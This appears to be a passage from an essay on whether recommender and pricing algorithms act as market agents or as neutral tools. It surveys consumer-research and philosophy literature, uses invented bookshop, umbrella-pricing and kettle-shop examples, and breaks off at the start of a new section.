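# Algorithms as market agents or neutral tools: the debate in consumer research and the evidence from platforms

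## What does it mean to say that an algorithm acts in a market?

Online shops, streaming services, travel sites and ride-hailing companies use software to determine which items a customer sees, in what order, and often at what price. Consumer researchers disagree about how to describe this software. Some say it takes an active part in markets and helps shape what people experience, choose and pay. Others see it as a tool that carries out the wishes of the companies that run it and the customers who use it. Much of the disagreement arises because sociologists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "agency" to mean quite different things.

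An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into a desired output. Airoldi and Rokka (2022), in *Algorithmic consumer culture*, call it a computational recipe. In the nineteenth century, "computers" were people who worked through such recipes by hand. The important distinction for markets is between rule-following and machine-learning programs. In a rule-following program, a programmer writes the rule, for instance "show the cheapest item first". In a machine-learning program, the programmer writes a procedure that extracts a rule from data, so the rule depends on what many customers did. Airoldi and Rokka note that even developers cannot fully explain the output of the more complex learning systems.

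A platform is a service that connects buyers with sellers, or audiences with content, and sets the rules for their dealings. Airbnb is a platform, and so is the part of Amazon where outside sellers offer goods. A retailer that sells only its own stock online is not a platform in this sense, though it may run much the same software.

The debate is mainly about two kinds of software. The first, the recommender system, selects and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting what the user will click, watch or buy. The European Union's Digital Services Act defines this category broadly. Its definition, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, covers any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information to users or to set the order and prominence of that information, including after a search. Ranked search results for "running shoes" therefore count,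 as does a row of products labelled "recommended for you".

A pricing algorithm sets or suggests prices automatically from data on demand, costs or rivals. Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, define the practice as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices". Airlines have used such systems for decades, and in 2013 Airbnb introduced a tool to help hosts set prices. Spann and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that a third of Amazon sellers of best-selling products probably priced by algorithm.

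### One recommendation and one price change

Suppose a customer opens the page of a large online bookshop. The shop already holds a record of what she has bought and looked at. Amazon's *2026 profiling report annex 1* (2026) gives an example of what a company can do with such a record: from a customer's earlier purchases and reading history, Amazon might infer the probability that she will buy a particular trending book. (Customers can opt out of these inferences.)

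The software then has to get from an enormous catalogue to a short list. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a technical paper on recommendation, describes a typical pipeline with three stages:

1. Candidate generation pulls a small set of possibly relevant items out of what may be billions. One common method is collaborative filtering, which looks for items that people with similar histories chose.
2. Ranking scores each candidate by some predicted response, such as the chance of a click or the time the user will spend on it.
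3. Re-ranking adjusts the order for business objectives, among them variety, fairness and revenue.

The third stage can reverse the order implied by the second. Suppose the software predicts a 4% chance that a customer will buy a certain novel and a 3% chance that she will buy a cookbook. A shop that ranks by predicted sales puts the novel first. But if the shop earns $3 on the novel and $6 on the cookbook, the expected earnings are 12 cents and 18 cents, so a shop that ranks by expected earnings puts the cookbook first. The customer can't tell from the page which calculation produced the list.

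When a shopper clicks on a recommended cookbook, the click is added to her record and to the data the software uses to make its next predictions, for her and for people like her. In this feedback loop, an algorithm's output changes behaviour, and the behaviour becomes the data for the next output. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, divides the loop into collection (from user to data), learning (from data to model) and serving (from model back to user). Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, call the cycle potentially endless.

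The loop makes it hard to tell what effect the software had. The record shows that the customer clicked on the cookbook when it was at the top, but not what she would have clicked on if the novel had been there. *Social Physics* (2026) counts recommenders, navigation systems and marketplaces as large-scale interventions that often run without an untreated control group.

Spann and colleagues break an automated price change into input data, pricing rules, an output price, and a step in which the firm monitors the results and adjusts. For example, an umbrella seller's program might check a rival's price every hour. When the rival drops its price from $20 to $18, the new price is the input. The rule is to undercut the rival by 10 cents but never go below $16, so the output is $17.90. If the rival later drops to $15, the program stops at $16, and the seller may look at the week's sales and decide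 to change that minimum.

Under a different rule, the program tries $17.90 on some days and $18.40 on others and records the results, instead of undercutting by a fixed amount. Each umbrella costs the seller $12. The seller sells 50 a day at $17.90, for a profit of $295, and 48 a day at $18.40, for a profit of $307.20, so the program shifts towards the higher price. Somebody told the program to look for profit, but nobody told it to charge $18.40. A customer who sees only the price cannot tell this program from the first.

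Automation can also matter simply because it makes price changes cheap. Spann and colleagues studied a chain of gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums, with 225 stores in the United States and Canada. The chain used to change its prices only twice a year, largely because printing new tags and deciding on new prices took so much labour. Electronic shelf labels allowed software to set prices in the shops at much lower cost.

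### Three senses of agency

The weakest sense of acting comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, for whom anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs is an actor. The test is to compare the course of events with and without the thing. Driving a nail with a hammer is a different activity from driving one without, so a hammer is an actor, as are a kettle, a shopping list and a speed bump. Latour thought things could influence people in many ways short of determining what they do, such as by permitting, encouraging, suggesting or blocking an action. In this sense, which we can call difference-making agency, a thing acts if the outcome would have been different without it or with another thing in its place.

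The second half of that definition matters for recommenders because a page of products always has some order, so a claim that a ranking made a difference always compares it with another ranking. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Twitter showed one group of users posts from the accounts they followed in reverse chronological order, and gave another group the personalised timeline. Personalisation substantially amplified political messages, and it amplified those of mainstream right-wing parties more than those of their counterparts on the left. An experiment like this is the best evidence of difference-making agency, since the groups differ only in the software. Comparing people who follow many recommendations with people who follow few is much weaker evidence, because keen shoppers may both follow more recommendations and buy more.

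The usual complaint about difference-making agency is that too many things have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry notes that agency is virtually everywhere in a very broad sense, in which things act on each other whenever they enter into causal relations. A printed price list has agency in this sense, so showing that an algorithm has it too does not yet distinguish the algorithm from the list.

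Adaptive agency requires more, namely that the system change its own behaviour in response to results, without step-by-step instruction. The standard source, Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), gives three criteria. Interactivity means that the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state. Autonomy means that it can change its state without a stimulus. Adaptability means that it can change the "transition rules" by which it gets from one state to the next. None of the three requires a mind. Floridi and Sanders also hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer has chosen to look at.

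The umbrella seller's first program is interactive, because its price moves when the rival's does. Its hourly timer arguably makes it autonomous as well. It is not adaptable, because its rule stays the same and only the seller can move the price floor. The second program comes closer, since its own sales results alter how it prices, but whether it counts as adaptable depends on the level of abstraction. An observer who sees only prices would say the program has changed its rule, while an engineer who reads the code would say it has followed one rule throughout, "move towards whatever earned more", and only some stored numbers have changed. Most discussion of learning systems takes the observer's view, which is reasonable if applied consistently.

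To show adaptive agency, a researcher would give the system the same inputs before and after a period of experience and check that the output differs even though nobody edited the program in between. Outsiders can rarely run this test on a commercial platform. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that the available data usually omit what the system recommended at the previous step, and that researchers do not know how often platforms retrain their models.

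Some philosophers deny that the three criteria are enough. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's tentacle would satisfy them. Three-fifths of the animal's nervous system lies in its tentacles. A tentacle controls where it bends when it fetches an object, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after it is cut off. Still, we say that the octopus fetched the object, because the tentacle's movements make sense only as part of the whole animal. Figà-Talamanca thinks that AI systems are in the same position with respect to the people and organisations around them. On this argument, a part may really adjust, but it does not follow that the part is the agent.

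The strongest sense is intentional agency, which is what most philosophers have meant by "agency": the system has aims or reasons and acts for them. On the standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an event is an intentional action if the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar has done both things, but only the first intentionally. Likewise, if a ranking raises what customers spend, that alone does not show that anyone, or anything, put the expensive brand first for that purpose.

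Philosophers disagree about what counts as evidence that an algorithm acts. Daniel Dennett holds that we can ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. On that test, a researcher might block a pricing program's usual route to higher profit and see whether it finds another, as we would expect if it aimed at profit. Realists also require internal states that represent the goal and produce the behaviour. An instruction to maximise clicks is not obviously such a state, since engineers wrote it and the system may contain nothing that represents clicks as worth having. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung prefers to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect its surroundings, and how far it can plan ahead and act for reasons. A typical recommender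 would probably score higher on direct effect than on planning.

Other writers prefer not to tie agency to intention. Floridi's more recent position, in the announcement of his lecture *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, is that AI is a new kind of agency that shapes outcomes without understanding or intention. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) treat agency as a status that people confer in social and legal settings and that can vary with the observer. They warn that when the public accepts AI models as agents, blame can shift away from the companies that build them.

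The senses are easy to mix up, even within a single text. Airoldi and Rokka describe algorithms as mediators that "actively shape consumer culture", which requires only that algorithms make a difference. But in a footnote about consumers in the same article, they borrow a definition of agency that requires an actor to act of its own volition.

### One hundred shoppers

An invented example shows how much the senses differ. A shop sells two similar kettles, A and B, to 100 shoppers. Twenty insist on A, twenty insist on B, and the other sixty buy whichever comes first on the page.

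| Order on the page | Sales of A | Sales of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first | 80 | 20 |
| B first | 20 | 80 |

Reversing the list shifts sixty sales. The shoppers have the same tastes in both rows, so the order alone explains the change. The list therefore has full difference-making agency.

The list did not change in response to sales, so the table contains no evidence of adaptive agency. It contains no evidence of an aim either, because the figures would be the same whether a manager had put A first to clear old stock, the order was alphabetical, or someone had tossed a coin. Nor do the figures show that the list changed what anybody wanted, since the sixty people had no preference between the kettles before they saw the page and may not have formed one afterwards.

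Suppose now that the shop adds a rule that puts yesterday's best-seller at the top. If A happens to come first on Monday, it sells 80, so it comes first on Tuesday and sells 80 again, and this continues as long as similar shoppers keep arriving. After a month the records show A outselling B by four to one, and an analyst might well conclude that the public prefers A, although equal numbers of people insist on each. This feedback loop has a lasting effect even though the rule never changes. The software would show evidence of adaptive agency only if it tried both orders, recorded the results and revised its own way of ranking. Even then, it would remain unclear whether the software was pursuing profit or only computing what its owner had asked for.

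The agentic-algorithm view holds that algorithms actively help produce consumer experience and market outcomes. On this view, they often do so as parts of assemblages (sets of people, objects and software whose capacities arise from their connections) and through agencing, the process by which such arrangements give market participants the capacity to act or take it away. The neutral-tool view holds that algorithms only carry out the purposes of their owners and users, or pass on preferences people already have.

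## What does the agentic view in consumer research claim?

The agentic-algorithm view grew out of actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour, John Law and a few others developed in the social study of science from the late 1970s. Lezaun (2017), in *Actor-Network Theory*, retells one of the theory's classic cases, Callon's 1986 account of a handful of marine biologists who introduced scallop harvesting on the coast of Brittany. The biologists had to deal with dissenting colleagues, ocean currents, parasites and scallop larvae whose behaviour varied. Callon described all these dealings in the same terms, as negotiations and alliances, whether they were with scientists or larvae.

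He did so on principle. Actor-network theorists refuse to decide, before the research begins, which kinds of thing can act. They also hold that agency belongs to associations of people and things, and only under certain conditions and for a certain time. In the online bookshop, the agent that acts on the customer is therefore the combination of the ranking program, the catalogue, customers' records and the staff who chose what to maximise, rather than the program alone.

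The theory also contains a direct denial that tools are neutral. In a dialogue in *Reassembling the social* (Latour, 2005), a professor tells a student that tools are never "mere" tools because they always modify the goals their user had in mind. Anyone who draws first with a lead pencil and then with charcoal will feel the difference. This claim goes further than difference-making agency. For example, a manager who wants satisfied readers but receives a daily count of clicks may, after a year, want clicks instead. The software would then have changed the purpose it was supposed to serve.

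Lezaun also reports an objection from the sociologists Harry Collins and Steve Yearley, who argue that a sociologist cannot independently find out what a scallop does and must rely on marine biologists, usually the ones who won the argument. Consumer researchers are in much the same position with algorithms, because their knowledge of how a commercial ranking system works often comes from the company that runs it.

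### From laboratories to markets

Callon later turned to economic life. Finch and Geiger, in *Of Goods as Boundary Objects and the Cyborgs who Manage Them*, summarise his programme as the study of how markets and calculation make each other. A shopper who wants to compare two kettles needs prices in the same currency, descriptions in a similar format and something that puts the two side by side. On this account, her ability to calculate comes partly from this equipment, and different equipment would make her a different kind of buyer.

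Callon calls this equipping "agencing." Ryan (2025), writing about the marketing profession in *The constant interplay between marketing, markets and digital technologies*, pairs it with "de-agencing," in which an arrangement displaces someone, and "re-agencing," in which an arrangement redistributes the work. Free online tools let a firm do research it once paid a specialist agency to do. The agency loses business, and the firm comes to depend on the tool's supplier. Marketers who use Google's Performance Max or Meta's Advantage+ give up direct control over which audiences their advertisements reach.

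Ryan concludes that such technologies are active participants in markets rather than neutral tools. Part of the argument is that every research method produces its own version of the consumer. A focus group shows people talking about products, while a predictive model shows a set of probable purchases, so marketers who rely on one will plan differently from those who rely on the other. But the market devices in this literature also include product labels and printed consumer guides. If those participate in markets too, then objects were market participants long before rankings were automated.

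### Consumers and smart objects

Hoffman and Novak (2018) brought a related approach into mainstream consumer research in *Consumer and Object Experience in the Internet of Things*. Researchers had usually treated consumer experience as a person's inner response to a branded object. Hoffman and Novak thought this too narrow for "smart" objects (everyday things with sensors, software and an internet connection) because consumers and these objects respond to each other. They turned to assemblage theory, according to which a whole has capacities that none of its parts has alone.

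Hoffman and Novak give a plainer account for managers in Marketing Intelligence Review's *Consumers and the Internet of Things* (2018), which starts with the example of a door lock. A smart lock keeps strangers out as an ordinary lock does, but it can also let a trusted person in to put away the groceries while the owner is at work, so the owner may come to see it more as a partner than as a guard. When the lock is connected to a camera and the household lights, it can take part in routines that no single device could perform. Hoffman and Novak suggest that once people own five or six such devices, the interactions among them start to matter more than the devices themselves. For example, one person whose lights turn blue when it rains finds the colour depressing and changes it to yellow, while another likes the blue and adds music, and neither result was part of the original design.

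In this framework, a consumer plays an agentic role when she affects the assemblage and a communal role when the assemblage affects her. Either role can enable or constrain, which gives four kinds of experience. Dalli's *The role of smart objects in consumption practices* applies the distinction to amateur cyclists, who now ride with satellite navigation, heart-rate sensors and training apps.

| | Enabling | Constraining |
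| --- | --- | --- |
| The consumer affects the assemblage | Self-extension: a cyclist adds a new device and lets it work with the others | Self-restriction: she sets limits on what the devices do |
| The assemblage affects the consumer | Self-expansion: she receives information about an attractive route | Self-reduction: she receives an alert about heavier traffic |

Dalli notes that cyclists who watch their data give less importance to the scenery, the wind and the sun, a drawback that a list of the bike computer's features would not show. The device changes what a ride is like, which is the kind of effect Hoffman and Novak wanted researchers to notice.

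Hoffman and Novak also hold that smart objects have experiences of their own, which people can try to understand by considering the roles the objects play in interaction. This is the most radical part of the framework and the least useful for the argument about markets, because a recommender can alter what a shopper buys whether or not it has experiences.

### Algorithmic consumer culture

Airoldi and Rokka moved the discussion from household objects to the learning systems of large platforms. They begin with a split among consumer researchers. Some expected digital technology to free consumers from the limits of place and possessions, while others thought surveillance and targeted marketing left consumers with almost no autonomy. Airoldi and Rokka put Hoffman and Novak in the first camp, which is a little unfair, since half of the table above consists of constraints.

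Airoldi and Rokka attribute four properties to algorithms, including opacity and authority. Algorithms are opaque partly because the models are complex. Companies also keep their code secret because it is valuable, and customers never see the items that the software has filtered out as irrelevant to them. Authority, in their account, means that the software classifies people and goods and establishes one ordering at the expense of others.

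Airoldi and Rokka's third property is non-neutrality. The data and models behind an algorithm contain cultural assumptions, even though its results look objective because they are calculated. Their main example is Safiya Noble's research on Google, in which a search for "black girls" returned pornographic and discriminatory pages. "Neutral" here means free of bias, so a system could be non-neutral merely by reproducing the prejudices of the pages it indexes. A defender of the neutral-tool view could accept this, since that view holds that algorithms pass on what is already there. But the view conflicts with Noble's further claim that the search engine amplified the stereotypes.

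Recursivity is the feedback loop between what consumers do and what algorithms show them. Airoldi and Rokka illustrate it with YouTube, which is likely to treat two videos as related if many people watch both. Viewers largely rely on the related videos to decide what to watch next, so the link between the two grows stronger. Skipping a song or hiding an advertisement also feeds the loop.

They call the whole process "articulation", a word borrowed from a 1997 study of the Sony Walkman by Paul du Gay, Stuart Hall and colleagues. An articulation is a link between separate things that holds in particular circumstances and could have been different. Walkman owners, for instance, linked the device with privacy on a crowded train. In algorithmic articulation, software makes the links, such as those between a shopper and a brand or between a search term and a set of pictures. People follow these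 links, ignore them or work against them.

Airoldi and Rokka look for control and resistance at three levels. At the individual level, marketers encode people as predicted identities and show them matching advertisements. People try to decode how the system classifies them, and some block the advertisements or enter false information.

At the collective level, platforms decide which posts and contacts are visible and so program much of social life. Users can sometimes exploit this programming for their own ends. Twitter's list of trending topics responded to sudden bursts of activity, and fans of a pop group in Italy coordinated their hashtags and retweets until their favourites appeared on the Italian and then the global list.

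The third level is the market, where algorithms represent groups of people and activists contest those representations. In 2015 the Swedish artist Johanna Burai noticed that a Google image search for "hand" returned only pictures of white hands. She spread pictures of black hands across the web and persuaded established media outlets to take part. Within a few months, her pictures were at the top of the results.

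Airoldi and Rokka conclude from cases like these that consumers are neither fully controlled by marketers nor fully in control of the market. They place the typical consumer nearer to domination than to freedom, because platforms know far more about their users than users know about platforms, and the skills needed for resistance are unevenly spread.

It is hard to say what evidence would count against this middle position. Suppose a man hides an advertisement for running shoes, and the platform then shows him hiking boots, which he buys. Airoldi and Rokka would place this towards the empowerment end of their scale, because his reaction made the content more relevant to him. A critic of surveillance would reply that he had just helped the platform to sell him something. The framework describes the loop correctly on either reading, but it has no measure to distinguish them. A researcher would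 need to know what he would have bought without the targeting, and whether he was glad he bought the boots.

In a footnote, Airoldi and Rokka tie agency to volition, using a definition from the consumer researcher Eric Arnould. It includes a looser alternative, that the actor proceeds by volition "or at least without the permission of others". This alternative is weak grounds for counting a recommender as an agent. A recommender ranks each page without separate permission, but its owner has authorised it to run, much as a shop assistant works under a standing instruction. The definition was also plainly written with people in mind.

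The footnote's definition of agency, which requires volition, is consistent with describing algorithms as non-human mediators if people have agency and software mediates. In actor-network theory, a mediator inevitably alters what it passes on, so it can be important without having a will. Part of the article supports this reading. When Airoldi and Rokka explain in their conclusion why they call the process dialectical, they attribute agency to marketers and consumers and separately describe automated systems as mediating. But they also call algorithms powerful participants in social life and align themselves with "flat" ontologies, which put people and things on the same level. A flat ontology is incompatible with a definition of agency that requires volition. Airoldi and Rokka could drop either the footnote or the flat ontology and keep most of their analysis, which depends only on algorithms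 making a difference and adapting to data.

### Platform markets and control over the choices

Wei and Geiger (2025), in *Algorithmic agencing in platform markets*, join Callon's market studies to critical research on algorithms. They see platforms as "algorithmic battlefields", where market participants actively try to influence the software that ranks products and personalises offers. They give algorithms four roles:

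- Algorithms are market actors, since they organise and rank products and so produce a personalised offer. Wei and Geiger call them "autonomous" in quotation marks, meaning that they can run without human intervention.
- They are targets of contestation. A seller who rewrites product titles to rise in the search results is contesting a ranking.
- They are boundary objects, a term from the sociology of science for something that several groups use for different purposes while treating it as the same thing. To an Airbnb host, a suggested price is advice on what to charge, while to the company it is a way of filling rooms.
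- They connect market systems. A results page that includes paid places, for example, ties the market for kettles to the market for advertising.

Only the first of these roles clearly requires the algorithm to do anything. A city's zoning map could fill the other three, because residents fight over it, builders and officials use it for different ends, and it links the land and housing markets. Those three roles explain why algorithms matter to so many people in a market, but they add little to the case that algorithms act.

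*Algorithms in Marketing Systems* (Commuri and Aggarwal, April 2026) is the most ambitious statement of the view so far. Commuri and Aggarwal shift attention from who chooses to who determines what can be chosen. Economists use "consumer sovereignty" to mean that buyers' choices direct what a market supplies. Commuri and Aggarwal add "configuration sovereignty", which belongs to whoever determines what is visible and available, and they argue that algorithms increasingly share in it.

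Removing a product from the list affects even customers with firm preferences, whom reordering the list does not. In the kettle shop, reversing the order of the page shifted sixty sales, but the forty shoppers with firm preferences still got the kettle they wanted. If the shop stops listing kettle B, the twenty who insist on B can't buy it there.

Commuri and Aggarwal claim that software now exercises authority once reserved for humans, such as department-store buyers' power over what goes on the shelves. They divide this authority into five dimensions (cognitive, temporal, informational, relational and normative) and describe four phases of development, from markets that people dominate, through mixed arrangements, towards algorithmic autonomy. Whether the firm that installed the software still holds the authority, and should be legally responsible for its use, is a separate question.

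Commuri and Aggarwal also name four new market failures: algorithmic lock-in, preference manufacture, sovereignty asymmetries and temporal exploitation. In the kettle shop, preference manufacture would presumably mean that the undecided sixty came to want A because the page kept putting it first. The sales figures did not show that this happened.

They argue that these failures compound instead of correcting themselves, and that traditional governance cannot address them. This is a strong claim, because a shop that hides good kettles should ordinarily lose customers to a shop that shows them. For the failure to grow, something has to block that correction. Customers may never learn what they missed, or the rival's software may have learned from similar purchases to hide the same kettles. Both are possible, but a general framework can't establish how often they happen in particular markets.

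### Theory and data

Most of this literature is conceptual. Airoldi and Rokka state that they did no empirical investigation, and their examples come from other people's research. The articles by Hoffman and Novak (2018), Wei and Geiger, and Commuri and Aggarwal are also theoretical. Ryan's is a commentary, and Dalli describes a preliminary analysis based on secondary sources and personal experience of cycling. In *The evolving consumer IoT* (2024), Hoffman and Novak extend their framework to generative AI, contrasting smart homes that run preset routines with home-made systems that behave unpredictably. That article is also mainly a framework, with advice for marketers.

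Novak and Hoffman (2023), in *Automation Assemblages in the Internet of Things*, analysed hundreds of thousands of applets from IFTTT ("If This Then That"), a web service that lets people link one internet service to another. An applet might turn on the porch light when a phone comes near the house. The collection is a rich record of what people automate and how automation practices emerge. It is less useful as evidence about learning algorithms, because an applet is a fixed rule that a person has chosen to switch on.

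Schöps, Reinhardt and Hemetsberger (2022), in *Sticky market webs of connection*, deal more directly with platform algorithms. They collected material about sustainable fashion from YouTube and Instagram, analysed it by computer and then read it closely. They conclude that people and algorithms jointly create the market's shared language and categories, both within each platform and across the two. Creators choose hashtags and design posts with the ranking software in mind, and the software determines how widely the posts spread.

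This is good evidence about how the parts of a market are connected. But Schöps and colleagues adopted from the start a theory on which any arrangement of people and software creates agency, so the study could illustrate algorithmic agency but was almost certain to find it. The comparison between platforms cannot isolate the algorithms' effect. YouTube pays its creators and favours professional video, whereas Instagram is easy for ordinary users to join and doesn't pay them directly, so the content would probably differ even if the ranking software were identical. Fieldwork such as Kaliyamurthy and Schau's ethnography can show how people understand these systems, but estimating the software's effect still requires a comparison with a different algorithm.

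### Is a shelf an actor too?

The triviality objection is that if anything that makes a difference is an actor, then so are supermarket shelves and printed price lists. A cereal at eye level, for example, will probably sell better than the same cereal near the floor. People who hold the neutral-tool view can accept that algorithms are actors in this sense without changing their minds, because they already accept that tools have effects.

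Actor-network theorists met a version of this complaint long before recommenders. The historian Simon Schaffer, in a review that Lezaun discusses, accused Latour of hylozoism, the attribution of life and agency to everything in the universe. Latour has described the theory's vocabulary as ridiculously poor and saw this as an advantage, because empty terms let a researcher list everything that matters in a case without first sorting it into people and things. This is a fair defence of a research method. It also means that "the algorithm is an actor" is an instruction to study the algorithm, and any findings have to come from that study.

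Another response is to rank objects instead of simply admitting them all as agents. Novak and Hoffman (2018), in *Relationship journeys in the internet of things*, distinguish agency, autonomy and authority, which Dalli explains as the capacity to affect and be affected, to function independently, and to control other things. A shelf has agency but very little autonomy. A navigation system that chooses a route and redirects the driver has a good deal of all three. The ranking is sensible, though agency contributes least to it, because autonomy and authority separate the navigation system from the shelf.

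Writers on algorithms usually point to more specific differences, the most important of which is learning. Airoldi and Rokka stress that machine-learning systems change with their data and often produce results that surprise people, which a shelf does not do. A shelf and its manager can adapt together, as when the manager rearranges it every month according to sales, but the manager decides on each change. A learning recommender can start showing cookbooks to people who buy tents without anyone deciding that it should. If researchers can show that a system revised its own ranking in response to results, they have shown adaptive agency, and the comparison with a shelf fails for that system.

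Some algorithms do not learn, such as a program that sorts kettles by price or an if–then applet. A feedback loop does not prove that a system learns, as the kettle shop's best-seller rule showed. Recursivity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and researchers whose argument relies on learning need to check whether the particular system learns.

Personalisation is also a real difference from a shelf, which looks the same to everyone. If the kettle shop can give each customer her own page, it can put A first for thirty of the undecided and B first for the other thirty, and sell fifty of each. It then controls sales much more finely than a shop with a single page, and no customer can tell from her own screen that other people saw something else. But a fixed rule could do all this, for instance by giving odd-numbered accounts one order and even-numbered accounts the other, so personalisation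 doesn't show that the system adapts.

Airoldi and Rokka regard software's ability to extract and connect data almost instantly as characteristic of algorithmic articulation. Speed alone is little evidence of agency, since a pocket calculator is also fast. It matters because it limits supervision and lets a loop repeat more often. The gift-shop chain that changed its prices twice a year could discuss every change. A program that changes prices every hour makes 8,760 rounds of changes in a year, so staff can check the rule and a sample of the results but not each price. When the program also learns, its behaviour can be far from what anyone expected by the time a person checks it.

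Of the three replies, only learning shows that an algorithm can have adaptive agency, rather than just make a difference to outcomes. Personalisation and speed increase an algorithm's effects and reduce human oversight, but they do so whether it learns or follows fixed rules. None of the three shows that an algorithm has aims of its own. The agentic view can still claim that, for some systems, neither the owner's instructions nor customers' existing tastes determine in advance what the software will show, or to whom. That claim is not trivial, though it is narrower than some of the language in this literature suggests.

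## What is the case for calling algorithms neutral tools?

Few people have defended the neutral-tool view at length, because most of those who hold it think it is obvious. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) reports that people with technical training sometimes endorse it, and quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that no object or algorithm is "ever either good or evil in itself". Fry thinks what matters is how they are used, and gives the example of GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

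Puntoni, Reczek and colleagues (2021) give the best-known description of this view in consumer research. In *Consumers and Artificial Intelligence*, they write that computer scientists often treat algorithms as neutral tools and evaluate them on efficiency and accuracy. By that standard, a music recommender is good if it correctly predicts what people will play and uses a reasonable amount of computing power.

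Puntoni and colleagues accept that accurate prediction benefits consumers, who get services that suit them and are spared some tiring decisions, but they argue that accuracy leaves out much of the consumer's experience. They cite Leila, a sex worker who had hidden her identity on Facebook and then found some of her regular clients under "People You May Know". Because she did know them, the suggestions would count as accurate, but they also risked exposing her real name. Puntoni and colleagues want to "bridge" the two perspectives by considering the social and psychological harms of AI alongside the benefits that engineers already measure.

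Their source for the computer scientists' view is Green and Viljoen (2020), in *Algorithmic Realism*, which is mostly about courts, police and public services. Green and Viljoen trace the view to formalism, in which somebody has to state a problem's inputs, outputs and goal mathematically before a program can solve it. The method can't account for anything left out of that statement. They argue that neutrality then means accepting whatever values already dominate. Predictive policing software, for example, looks apolitical only because it takes existing definitions of crime for granted.

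Green and Viljoen credit formalism with many of computer science's advances and do not want computer scientists to give it up. They compare the change they want to one in American law, where the twentieth-century legal realists began to study how laws affected people in practice but continued to use formal legal reasoning.

An engineer could reply that measuring accuracy is only a division of labour. Someone who tests a lock for strength need not believe that locks have no social effects. This is fair, but it means that the neutral-tool view has to rest on something more definite than a habit of measurement. People who call algorithms neutral may be making any of three claims:

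- Value neutrality is the claim that an artefact has no values apart from its use. A ranking program is no more good or bad than a hammer.
- Transmission is the claim that an algorithm passes existing preferences and market conditions into outcomes without adding to them. If kettle A outsells kettle B, that is because more people prefer A.
- Attribution is the claim that whatever an algorithm does is its owner's or user's act. If the program puts A first to clear old stock, the shop's manager has put A first.

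### Does a ranking program contain values?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gives the main defence of value neutrality in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). He responds to Langdon Winner's famous claim that the planner Robert Moses made the bridges over the Long Island parkways near New York too low for buses in order to keep Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Pitt asks to be shown the racism in the blueprint. He argues that it gives numbers for the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in it marks either number as a value.

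In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs the argument that technology is neutral. If artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, we could identify those values by examining the artefacts. We can't, so artefacts contain values only trivially or not at all. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. By this definition, a bridge can't have values, even if its builder, Robert Moses, endorsed segregation.

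The argument extends easily to software. Suppose the kettle shop's program scores each product by giving a weight of 0.7 to predicted sales and 0.3 to profit margin. Someone who reads the code will see how much profit margin affects the score, but won't find anything that could be called greed.

The main objection is that designers decide in advance what a program measures and rewards. Before any customer has used the page, the weight of 0.3 ensures that the more profitable of two equally popular kettles will come first, so customers' use of the page is not the source of that priority. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) suggest more generally that a technology is value-laden if its design alone gives us good reason to expect its effects to accord with some value.

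Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, makes a similar objection about machine learning. People who admit that values affect the training data and the use of the results often overlook the choices inside the program. For instance, an engineer may have to decide whether it is worse to hide a good product or to show a bad one. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, responds to Johnson's argument by looking for reasons based on evidence and accuracy for the design of learning algorithms. Some design choices do have such reasons. A setting that keeps the program from treating one week of unusually high sales as a trend improves its predictions whoever owns the shop, whereas a weight on profit margin does not.

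Someone who follows Pitt would reply that these values belong to the designers. The engineers or their managers wanted profit and chose the weight accordingly. All human decisions involve values, so it is trivial to say that the product of a decision reflects values.

Miller answers that values in built things outlast the decisions that put them there. If Winner's story is true, the bridges went on blocking buses long after public opinion had turned against segregation. Software is easier to alter than concrete, but Miller points out that organisations often keep old programs for decades because nobody fully understands them and replacing them is risky. A new manager of the kettle shop might run the program for years without knowing about the 0.3 weight on profit. Pitt's definition has trouble with this case if the original designers have since changed their minds about profit, because nobody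 now endorses the weight, yet it still pushes profitable kettles up the page.

Historians dispute Winner's account of the bridges, but Heyndels notes that even an imaginary counterexample would refute Pitt's claim that artefacts *cannot* embody values.

Heyndels finds Miller's case against Pitt unconvincing and offers a different one. An artefact has a function as well as a shape and a weight, and we cannot tell from a purely physical description whether a hammer is working properly. People can discover functions by ordinary research, such as reading historical records or testing a device. A programmer might learn from Twitter's code whether it artificially boosts the owner's posts, though someone who cannot program would not. This is a better reply to Pitt than Miller's because it meets the demand for evidence instead of disputing it. A programmer who found such a boost would have identified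 a priority by examining the artefact.

Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that Pitt's reason for calling a bridge neutral does not apply to AI. Pitt holds that people use values to rank options when they decide, and that a bridge is neutral because it makes no decisions. Artificial agents, however, do rank options and choose among them. Swoboda and Lauwaert restrict this argument to systems that pursue goals and adapt without human help. It would not work for every program that ranks options. A button that sorts kettles by price ranks them, but it would be odd to say that the button values thrift, because Pitt's account of values requires an endorsement as well as a ranking.

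Pitt's strong form of value neutrality is therefore hard to defend, but this weakens the neutral-tool view less than we might expect. If the values in a program are its designers' values, then the program carries out somebody's purposes, and this is close to attribution. The kettle shop's program can favour the shop over its customers and still be fully a tool.

### What people would have chosen anyway

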